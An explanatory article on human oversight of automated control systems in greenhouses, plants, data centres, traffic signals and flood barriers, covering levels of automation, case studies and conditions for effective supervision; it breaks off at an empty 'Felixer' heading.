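# Human oversight of automated environmental and industrial control systems fed by pervasive sensing

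## How sensors, automatic controllers and human supervisors fit together

Automatic control systems regulate many of the physical processes that people depend on, such as heating in buildings, flow in water and gas pipes, voltage on power lines and reactions in chemical plants. Each system measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts equipment to reduce the difference. People no longer operate the equipment themselves, but they remain responsible for the result. Human oversight means setting the system's targets, watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong.

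Engineers call this equipment operational technology. The US standards agency NIST defines the term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. The definition covers factories, power grids, building automation, transport systems and networks that only measure the environment. These systems can run in three modes. In manual mode, people control everything. In open-loop mode, the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the result, like a heater on a timer. In closed-loop mode, the equipment uses the result of each action to adjust the next one.

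### One control loop in a greenhouse

Most plant species grow best at air temperatures between 68 and 78°F (20 to 26°C), according to Nemali's *Temperature Control in Greenhouses*, a Purdue University guide. In an Indiana summer the air inside a greenhouse can easily pass 95°F, and in winter it falls far below what most crops need. A step controller, a small electronic device that costs far less than a full computer system, can open vents and light heaters so that a grower doesn't have to stay inside all day doing it by hand.

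The grower first chooses a setpoint, the temperature the controller should hold. In the worked example in eXtension's *Step controllers optimize greenhouse energy use*, the setpoint is 65°F (about 18°C). A sensor among the plants sends the air temperature to a control box that may be 100 feet away. If the air cools to 62°F, the controller switches on one heater. At 60°F it switches on a second, and it turns both off when the air is back at 65°F. On a sunny day, if the air warms to 70°F, the controller opens the intake shutters and runs a fan at low speed. At 73°F it speeds up the fan, at 76°F it starts a second fan, and at 79°F it starts a pump that wets a pad so that evaporation cools the incoming air. The heaters, shutters, fans and pump are the actuators, the devices that change the physical world on command.

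The loop closes through the air itself. A heater warms the air, the warmer air changes the next reading, and the reading changes what the controller does next. This is feedback, and it explains why so simple a device works. A cold wind and an open door both show up as a falling temperature, so the controller can respond to either without any information about the cause. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control in just these terms, as the active use of inputs to counteract disturbances so that outputs stay close to their setpoints. In symbols, the controller acts on the error

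e = y_s − y_m

where y_s is the setpoint and y_m the measured value. The true temperature, y, does not appear. If the sensor reads five degrees too warm, the loop will hold the greenhouse about five degrees too cold while the display shows nothing unusual.

Heat takes time to travel from the burner to the sensor, so the controller always works from a slightly outdated temperature. A controller that switched on and off at exactly the same temperature would also cycle its equipment constantly. Designers therefore leave a gap between the "on" and "off" temperatures and add a time delay between stages. UConn's *Replace your thermostats with an electronic controller?* compares two gaps for a 30-by-100-foot greenhouse in Connecticut, heated to 60°F on winter nights. A mechanical thermostat with a 6°F gap heats the air to 66°F before it shuts off, while an electronic controller with a 2°F gap stops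 at 62°F and saves about 750 gallons of fuel oil. Delay can cause worse problems than wasted fuel in other processes, where a controller that reacts strongly to an old reading overshoots the target, corrects too far the other way and may keep swinging.

The grower programs the stages, reads the display, answers the alarm if there is one, and uses the manual override, which UConn says is present at every stage.

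### Regulation, optimisation, monitoring and supervision

Regulation holds the greenhouse at 65°F. Deciding whether 65°F is the right temperature is a separate and harder problem, because it depends on fuel prices, weather and the state of the crop. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that greenhouse air responds in minutes and the crop in weeks, while a fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. The return on heat bought tonight therefore comes at a harvest many weeks away. The paper's simulated tomato greenhouse has six adjustable inputs: boiler heat, lamp power, carbon dioxide, vents, a thermal screen and a blackout screen.

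Van Laatum and colleagues combined two methods of choosing control actions. Model predictive control computes the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, here one hour, applies the first action and then repeats the calculation. Reinforcement learning trains a control policy by trial and error in simulation, which lets it take account of longer-term returns. The methods were compared on 25 weather records held back from training, using a measure of economic return that penalises departures from the permitted climate. The combination scored 54% higher than the learned policy alone and 80% higher than predictive control alone. The simulations covered single days, so they did not test the method over a growing season. The researchers cite the growing scarcity of experienced horticultural staff as one reason to automate such decisions.

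Large plants make the same division formally. Skogestad describes a regulatory layer that stops the process drifting, a supervisory layer that coordinates the loops and keeps the plant within its limits, and an optimisation layer that minimises operating cost. Each layer's output is the setpoint, or target, for the layer below. Choosing what to hold steady is a separate decision. Skogestad gives the example of a marathon runner who wants the shortest time and must choose between keeping a constant speed and keeping a constant heart rate.

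The upper layers also have to run more slowly than the lower ones. The textbooks that Skogestad cites recommend that an upper loop's response time be at least 4 or 5 times that of the loop below it, and engineers often aim for 10 times to leave a margin. At a ratio of 3 or below, the two loops start to interact and performance gets worse, because the upper loop issues new setpoints before the lower one has finished responding to the old ones. The same limit applies to anything that writes setpoints, so an operator or AI system that changes them too often can upset a process that was stable without those changes.

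Unlike control, monitoring changes nothing by itself. In an example from NIST, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room but is not connected to the cooling equipment, so someone in a control centre has to see the reading and switch on an extra air conditioner.

In process engineering, "supervisory control" means the middle layer, which may be fully automatic, but in the study of human oversight it means a person setting goals for automatic controllers, watching them and intervening without operating the process directly. The two often coincide in practice. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), places a manager at the top of the hierarchy, followed by a process engineer and an operator, with automatic regulation underneath. The slides also report that real-time optimisation is rare in industry and that manual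 control is still common. Skogestad likewise finds that most plants have no optimisation layer. Without one, economic choices are left to rules inside the control layer or to people, often the same people who watch the plant.

Sites vary widely in how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action they leave to machines, and the same control loop can use different kinds of machine. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a small experimental greenhouse, with a live plant inside, in which controllers built on language models ran a 100-watt heater and a set of fans. A thermostat could take their place in the same loop.

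### From the valve to the business network

A real installation contains many loops. Engineers usually map them with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The version below follows guidance on AI in operational technology from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in several other countries.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
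|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that run individual loops | Lightweight models that detect local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and databases of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
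| 4 and 5: Business networks | Ordinary corporate computing | Workflow and data analysis, including language models and AI agents |

The operator works mainly at Level 2, through a human-machine interface. Its screens show the state of the process and its history, and its controls change setpoints and other parameters. On a single site such as a refinery, the screens usually belong to a distributed control system. For assets spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, power lines or railways, they belong to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers readings from remote sites into one control centre. NIST's guide describes a control centre that polls its field devices at set intervals, for instance every 5 or every 60 seconds, and sends back new setpoints as needed. Between polls, the operator sees readings from the last poll. The system can also send some commands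 without the operator, and in the guide's railway example it can stop a train that is about to enter a flooded section of track.

Smaller installations may have no operator in this sense. NIST notes that when a single local controller runs a machine or assembly line, there is generally no central server or operator screen, and the control loop runs with very little human involvement.

Hazardous plants have an independent safety layer beside the ordinary control system. In chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, this is usually a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators serve only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It is separate from the main controller so that it should still work if that controller fails. A greenhouse version would be a second thermostat, with its own sensor, that cuts off the burner above a certain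 temperature. Spare equipment is a different kind of protection. Nemali recommends several heaters in a large greenhouse partly so that the plants survive if one breaks down, but if a single controller runs all the heaters, they will all stay off if it fails.

Older safety systems had no connection to the rest of the plant. Some newer ones exchange data with the main control system or share a device with it. As NIST points out, this gives operators more information, but it also makes the safety systems less isolated. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and that humans are responsible for physical safety.

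### What pervasive sensing adds

For most of the history of industrial control, instruments were expensive, so engineers installed them only where a control loop needed one. Pervasive sensing means measuring a place or process with many cheap, networked sensors instead. The automation company Emerson has used the phrase as a trademark, and *Sense More and Solve More with Pervasive Sensing* (Vandeput, 2016), written by a member of its staff, explains the commercial case. Adding one wired temperature probe to an old plant can require scaffolding, a fire permit, new drawings and cabling. A wireless sensor avoids most of that, so a plant can measure pump vibration or the condition of a seal, which workers used to check on their rounds or guess at. This is a vendor's account, but its point about cost is plausible.

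The first benefit of pervasive sensing is that it measures more places, more often. Hancke, Silva and Hancke (2012), in *The Role of Advanced Sensing in Smart Cities*, expected continuous measurement of bridges, roads and buildings to replace scheduled inspections, and cited one planned city, PlanIT Valley, that aimed to install 100 million sensors. Dense data also make it possible to infer things that no instrument measures. *Multi-State Modeling of Greenhouse Cucumber Yield Dynamics Under Microclimate Effects* (2025) uses climate readings to estimate how long a cucumber crop will stay in its present yield class and how likely it is to move up or down in the short term. A grower who acts on such an estimate, for example by raising the humidity setpoint in a dim, dry week, is relying on a statistical model as well as on the sensors.

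Remote access is the other large change. Hancke and colleagues describe how utilities first read electricity meters by hand, then collected the readings automatically, and later installed meters with two-way links. A two-way link can carry commands as well as readings. NIST describes industrial networks in which commands start in business software and pass through a platform, possibly in an off-site data centre or the cloud, before they reach the equipment.

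Adding sensors to a control system does not extend what its actuators can do. *AgriSense* (2026) tested AI decision support in a simulated greenhouse and found that in hot, dry conditions the modelled equipment could not reach every target, however well the system measured the air. It recommends that a supervisory controller separate proposed targets from those the actuators can achieve. Humidity similarly limits wet-pad cooling. By Nemali's figures, a wet pad can in theory cool 80°F air to 60°F at 40% relative humidity but only to 70°F at 60%, and extra hygrometers would not change that. The gap between measurement and control is wider in the open environment, where a river basin may have hundreds of gauges but only a handful of gates.

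### How fast these processes move

How fast a system must respond determines what a human supervisor can do. When a fault strikes a power line, a protective relay disconnects the line in a fraction of a second. A control centre that polls every few seconds would not yet have registered the fault, so relays are programmed locally and act without instructions. The automatic system that keeps generation equal to demand is slightly slower, sending new targets to power plants every 2 to 15 seconds, according to Dowling and Zavala's *Redesigning Decision-Making Architectures to Exploit Multi-Scale Electricity Markets*. Penn State's *Coordination Challenges in Time and Space* gives a range of half an hour to 28 hours for restoring power grid service after an outage.

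Chemical plants are slower. Dowling and Zavala put regulation at seconds to minutes, supervisory control at minutes to hours, and optimisation at hours to days. Many units, such as those that separate mixtures, take hours to respond to a change. Irrigated soil dries out over days, and a wetland or forest may need a season or more to show the effect of a new water level.

In the fastest processes, a person can only choose the settings beforehand and study the record afterwards. When a process takes hours, people have time to intervene if they notice a problem. Very slow processes give people plenty of time but little feedback, so a grower who picks a poor temperature today may not see the effect until the fruit ripens. In its list of design considerations, NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but also notes that people may be unable to meet the timing that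 some processes demand.

Any network of this kind raises three questions. The first is who controls it. Whoever can change the setpoints governs the process, and that may be an on-site operator, a supplier with a remote connection or an AI system. The second is how the network can fail, since many control loops and the people monitoring them depend on the same sensors and links. The third is whether people can still supervise it, which requires noticing a problem, understanding it and changing the outcome in time.

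## How much authority automated controllers have been given

The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action a machine performs instead of a person. It depends on what people permit as well as on what the machine can do. A thermostat switches on a heater without anyone's approval, while a far more sophisticated program that works out better timings for traffic lights may need an engineer to approve each change.

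### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The version that later researchers use has ten levels.

| Level | How the person and the computer share a decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
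| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked |
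| 9 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the person |

The important boundary for oversight is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the system takes no action unless a person does something, but from level 6 upwards it can go ahead without approval, so a supervisor's distraction or absence has the same effect as approval.

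A single number for a system's level of automation can be misleading, because a machine may do one part of a job entirely and leave another part to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The server-room sensor described earlier, which has no connection to the cooling, automates only the first, while a protective relay on a power line automates all four.

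### Capability and authority

A controller's authority, meaning what it may do without approval, often differs from its capability. A relay can do very little, but engineers give it complete authority over one switch because no person could act fast enough. A program that can plan signal timings across a whole city may have no authority at all.

A controller's authority also depends on where its commands enter the system. A controller with authority over setpoints gives new targets to conventional control loops, which still do the regulating. One with authority over actuators moves the valve or motor directly, so no conventional loop stands between a strange command and the equipment. Setpoint authority is not always weaker, because one new target for chilled water can affect every room in a building, while a valve command may affect a single pipe.

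### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators also found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then let the system control the cooling directly.

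Every five minutes, the cloud-based software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators have written. The data centre's control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over. Google also gave up some energy savings by restricting the system's operating range.

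The improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Google measured this against the site's past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from a company that advises and certifies data centres, warns that the savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another site would achieve.

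*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that made a fairer comparison. The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their program read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings for the plant that chills the cooling water, some of which were setpoints and others switched equipment on or off. The program and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The program used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, although Trane had tuned its controller beforehand.

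Giving the program this authority meant writing down its limits, which proved difficult. Building managers could recognise unacceptable situations when they saw them, but had never had to list them all in advance. They and the researchers ended up with 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. Some combinations of action limits ruled out every possible action.

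The program could guarantee the limits on its actions, simply by never choosing a forbidden one. The limits on conditions depended on a forecast. For each condition, the program kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the forecast value, σ is the amount by which the program's several neural networks disagree about it, α sets the safety margin and u is the limit. If the forecast is wrong, the building can break the limit anyway. In practice the program respected these limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. It also had permission to experiment, and sometimes chose an action partly to learn what it would do.

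The conventional system kept some authority throughout, as its safety checks could alter a command before it reached the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the program handed back control when it could find no safe action. The survey describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### A distillation column in Japan

The clearest case of an AI system with authority over actuators is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant separates butadiene from similar substances in a distillation column, where the liquid level has to stay steady while the process uses as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation couldn't do both as the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

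*"A world's first" is now routine*, written by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, describes how the system gained authority in steps. It first learned in a simulator, through reinforcement learning. Next it proposed valve positions, which operators typed into the plant's control system. It then moved the valves itself for 35 days in January and February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, it resumed and ran for almost a year before the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023, and the plant still uses it.

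Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and kept the process steady while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The supplier and its customer produced these figures themselves, comparing the AI with earlier manual operation, not with manual operation over the same period. Still, a year of continuous running is much stronger evidence than a short demonstration.

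Operators can stop the AI and go back to the conventional control system, and the plant has separate safety equipment. During the first 35 days, though, the AI was moving the valves in ways the operators hadn't thought of, and several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. An override is of little use if operators have to check that they have permission before using it.

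### Tractors, greenhouses and a flood barrier

Some farm machines now control their own movement. John Deere announced a driverless version of its 8R tractor in January 2022. Software steers the tractor and uses satellite positioning to keep it inside a mapped boundary. It also checks camera images for obstacles and stops the tractor if something is in the way. The farmer takes the tractor to the field, starts it from a phone and can then leave. The launch shows how much authority John Deere was willing to give the tractor, but not how well the tractor farms.

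In a 2018 greenhouse trial at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, five teams each had four months to grow cucumbers remotely in a 96-square-metre compartment. Their algorithms chose setpoints for heating, ventilation, lighting, carbon dioxide and watering, while an ordinary process computer operated the equipment. One team did better than the growers who ran a comparison compartment by hand. Each team had only one compartment, so luck could explain some of the difference, but the trial showed that software could set the climate for a real crop over a whole growing period.

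In the Netherlands, a computer has the authority to close the Maeslant barrier, a pair of huge floating gates that protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges. The control system combines measurements with forecasts and starts to close the gates if it predicts that the water at Rotterdam will rise three metres above the national reference level. Staff watch the process and can take over. The system first closed the barrier automatically because of high water in December 2023. It follows fixed rules, and the Dutch government gave it this authority decades before the current wave of AI.

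### Traffic signals

The best-documented recent AI system for traffic lights can't change the lights itself. Google Research's *Green Light* describes a service that uses driving data from Google Maps to work out how existing signals behave and where better timing would reduce stops. It needs no new roadside equipment. City engineers see each suggestion on a dashboard, accept or reject it, and make any accepted change with their own tools, which can take as little as five minutes.

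Boston began using Google's Project Green Light in April 2024. By May 2025, it covered 114 of the city's intersections, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that delays at newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%. INRIX, a traffic-analysis company, evaluated the results with the city. The programme concentrates on congested spots, some of which might have improved anyway.

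Nearly all of these systems fall at one of two points on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Green Light and Google's original cooling adviser are at level 4, where the computer recommends and people do the rest. The later cooling systems, the distillation column, the tractor, the greenhouse algorithms and the flood barrier are at about level 7, because they act without approval while people watch. The scale describes how approval works but not how much is at stake, since the same level covers a controller for two valves and a barrier that protects a city.

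### AI agents in plants and control rooms by late 2026

Each of the systems described so far was built for one task. Since 2025, suppliers have also promoted AI agents, which combine information from many systems and can plan and carry out a series of steps. These agents still have little authority in industry. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by employees of a company that builds industrial control systems, reports that most deployments only monitor equipment and notify people. In its typical example, an agent detects that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run, rather than on elapsed time, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. The paper also reports that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules about how the tools may interact with critical systems,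 so official deployments may understate actual use.

Data centres have gone further in giving authority to automated controllers. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI system to make.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
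| Controlling equipment, such as changing setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

Support drops by more than half between analysis and control. This fits the four-function model, in that people are much more willing to let automated systems analyse data than act on it. The survey measured what operators would permit, not what they had installed. Donnellan and colleagues think that reports of AI mistakes in other businesses have made operators cautious, and they expect attitudes to change as people gain experience with specialised tools.

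Even so, the supply of such tools is growing. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data-centre suppliers said they already offered AI features and another 25% said they were developing them. Products that set cooling automatically are on sale, including those from Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics (Uptime Institute, 2025). These products use models built for a particular site, not the language models behind chatbots. The availability of a feature is also weak evidence of how much authority controllers have been given, because customers may leave it switched off or use it only for advice.

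*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article sponsored by the industrial software company AVEVA, cites a survey in which 66% of manufacturers said that they use or plan to use AI agents. Because the figure combines current use with plans, it does not show how many manufacturers have deployed agents. AVEVA's product chief, despite having good reason to be optimistic, expects AI to work mostly as an adviser for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, repetitive tasks.

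For power grids, the evidence concerns tools still in development. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding does not show that the tools have been given authority to control equipment such as circuit breakers. Researchers have also tested language models as plant supervisors, but these experiments are not evidence that the models have authority in working plants.

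### When people accept almost all the advice

A system that only recommends actions has no formal authority. But if its operators accept 98% of its recommendations, it may determine nearly everything that happens.

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether an engineer has any control over the outcome. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations would do harm, an engineer who studies them all and rejects exactly those 20 accepts 98%. An engineer who rejects 20 at random also accepts 98%, but most likely catches none of the harmful ones and so has no control. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out whether each rejects bad recommendations, for instance by inserting a few that are known to be wrong.

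Manchester's engineers exercise real authority over Green Light. *Traffic control*, from heise online, reports that they repeatedly ignored its recommendations because they sometimes time signals to give buses priority or to slow commuters in residential areas. Green Light tries to reduce stops and did not take those goals into account. In Seattle, planners reversed a change that had brought no benefit. Boston's engineers also keep in practice by timing signals themselves. They retimed 81 signals by traditional methods in the same financial year, and they typically make more than 1,000 real-time adjustments a month. The city's figure of 114 intersections counts only changes that engineers made, so it doesn't show how often they rejected a recommendation.

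The pace of decisions also matters. Boston's 114 intersections averaged about two a week, which leaves time to visit each junction and think. A cooling program that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each decision contained 12 settings, as in the experiment with Trane, an operator would have to approve 3,456 values a day. Approval at that rate would be a formality, and it would be more honest to give the program authority within firm limits and have people supervise those limits.

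An automated adviser has some authority even when a person carefully reviews its advice, because it selects which issues to raise. Green Light, for example, gives advice only on the intersections it selects. An engineer who only reviews its suggestions can reject a bad change but may never notice a better one that it didn't suggest.

An advisory system therefore has only nominal authority as long as the people who receive its advice have their own information, enough time to use it and the freedom to refuse. If they lack any of these, the system has real authority, whatever its place on the scale. At Yokkaichi, operators spent one stage of the project typing the AI's recommended valve positions into the control system. If they had just copied the numbers, the AI would have been controlling the plant. But they had run those valves by hand for years, so they could judge the numbers as they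 typed. New operators who have only watched the AI do the job will find that harder.

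## What makes human oversight effective

What the operators at Yokkaichi knew and could do determined whether they controlled the plant or only copied numbers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) base a general definition of effective oversight on such conditions. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what must be true of a person who can do that reliably.

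### Four conditions on the supervisor

A supervisor needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects of its actions. How much they need depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but with a program that ranks university applications, an admissions officer may only need to be able to ignore the ranking. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only appears to offer a choice.

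Supervisors cannot use their power effectively without epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. They have to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A grower whose temperature sensor reads five degrees too warm can turn up the heaters but sees no reason to. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI did not know the extent of their own authority.

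The remaining conditions concern the supervisor's state of mind. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. A plant manager whose bonus depends on output may be fully able to shut down a dangerous process and still delay doing it.

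Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an "effective" supervisor is effective enough for the setting. They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They acknowledge that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave the definition vague. The definition also can't show that real supervisors meet the conditions, and they cite critics who point to evidence that people miss the errors of automated systems and sometimes overrule correct results.

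### Meaningful human control

The older idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies it to the whole arrangement of people and machines and sets two conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, if a clinic with stricter temperature needs moved into a building and the cooling program's behaviour didn't change, the program would not be tracking the reasons that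 matter there, however much energy it saved.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a supplier's programmers know a controller's weaknesses but assume the site manager will answer for its effects, while the manager accepts responsibility but overestimates the controller. This doesn't meet the requirement, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

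A system can meet these conditions with nobody watching it, because the reasons it tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers. It can also meet them while being used to do wrong. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon is still under meaningful control. Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition would disqualify that commander as a supervisor. The two accounts fit together well for industrial control. A cooling program that makes 288 decisions a day has to track the right reasons in the decisions nobody checks, and when a decision needs checking, a supervisor has to meet Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

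### Monitoring, manual operation and liability

A person who can only watch a process is monitoring it rather than overseeing it, because they lack the causal power to change it. Manual operation also differs from oversight, because the operator's own actions run the process.

Writers on automation usually describe a person's position relative to the control loop. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a human is "in the loop" if the system acts only with that person's approval, which suits infrequent decisions. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts independently while the person receives updates and gives guidance. A human is "out of the loop" if the system acts alone, apart from some possible initial guidance. The boundary between "in" and "on" falls between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

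*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a sharper distinction from the philosophers Baum and Laux. A person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the result, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override what it produces. Only the second, corrective role counts as oversight. The Yokkaichi operators were in the loop because they typed in the valve positions, but to be overseers they also had to be ready to refuse a number. People can oversee a system by setting limits beforehand, intervening while it runs, or reviewing its work afterwards.

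These labels can be misleading. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that people also use "in the loop" to mean only that a colleague is kept informed. A company could truthfully say that its engineers are in the loop when all they get is a weekly email.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. The law can therefore make a company pay for damage that none of its staff could have prevented. Naming a "responsible operator" doesn't give that operator any control, and people seem to notice when they have none. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had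 one. The experiment didn't measure performance, but people who feel this way may also put less effort into supervising.

### The time budget

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as something that can destroy knowledge and power. A supervisor with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and may be unable to use an override that is available only for an instant. In physical processes time deserves a condition of its own, because engineers can often calculate the deadline. Supervision works only if

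t_detection + t_diagnosis + t_action + t_response < T

where t_response is the time the equipment takes to have its effect. T is the time budget, the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented.

Suppose the water in a tank is 20 cm below its limit and rising by 2 cm a minute, so it will reach the limit in 10 minutes. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice, 5 to find the cause and 1 to open a relief valve, and the valve takes another 2 to stop the rise. The water therefore stops rising after 11 minutes, 2 cm over the limit, even if the operator has full authority, good instruments, a clear head and the best intentions.

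| Change | Time needed (minutes) | Time budget (minutes) | Margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| The operator's command becomes instant | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A faster valve takes effect in half a minute | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| An alarm on the rate of rise cuts detection to 1 minute | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| A display of flow in and out cuts diagnosis to 3 minutes | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Staff keep the normal water level 5 cm lower | 11 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
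| The operator opens the valve first and diagnoses afterwards | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Speeding up the command is the only change that doesn't help enough, because it leaves the operator no spare time. Opening the valve before diagnosing the fault saves the most time, but it makes sense only if someone has already established that this is safe whatever the cause.

An independent safety layer could open the valve without the operator. The water rises 4 cm in the two minutes the valve takes to work, so a trigger set 5 cm below the limit leaves a margin of 1 cm. But if a worse fault makes the water rise at 4 cm a minute, it will rise 8 cm in that time and pass the limit by 3 cm. The operator's time budget would also shrink to 5 minutes, and none of the changes in the table would then be enough alone.

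### The Maeslant barrier

The Dutch government designed the Maeslant storm-surge barrier so that a computer decides when to close it. *Maeslant Barrier*, by Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, lists two triggers for closing it, either a forecast water level of 3 metres for Rotterdam or one of more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team that can take over from the computer is on hand whenever the agency expects flooding.

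According to CGI, which built the decision system, people fail once in every 1,000 decisions, so the ministry judged that a computer would be safer. The figure is doubtful, because error rates vary greatly with the task and conditions, and CGI was selling the alternative. The ministry's choice is defensible even without it, because the decision is narrow, it depends on measurements and forecasts, and people would rarely get to practise it. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen) uses an estimate of one closure in 10 years.

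At the Oosterschelde barrier, the Dutch put people in charge and made automation the backup, the reverse of the arrangement at the barrier further north. Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986) describes a team that gives the orders, with a computer system that helps and checks it. If the team fails and the water gets too high, an automatic emergency system closes the barrier, and its commands bypass the main computer.

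Both arrangements can meet the conditions for effective oversight. At the Maeslant barrier, people set the closing level in advance, so the system closes the barrier for a reason that they chose and can revise. The system acts on a forecast, which also gives the standby team some time before the surge arrives. The team's knowledge is the weaker point, because if the team relies on the same forecast as the computer, an error in that forecast will affect both.

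Engineers can also examine the software long before a storm. Beers et al. (2025) investigated how far they could model the program that carries out each phase of a closure in a formal language that allows mathematical checks of its behaviour. Such checks can show that the software follows its rules, but not that 3 metres is the right level for a closure.

### Felixer

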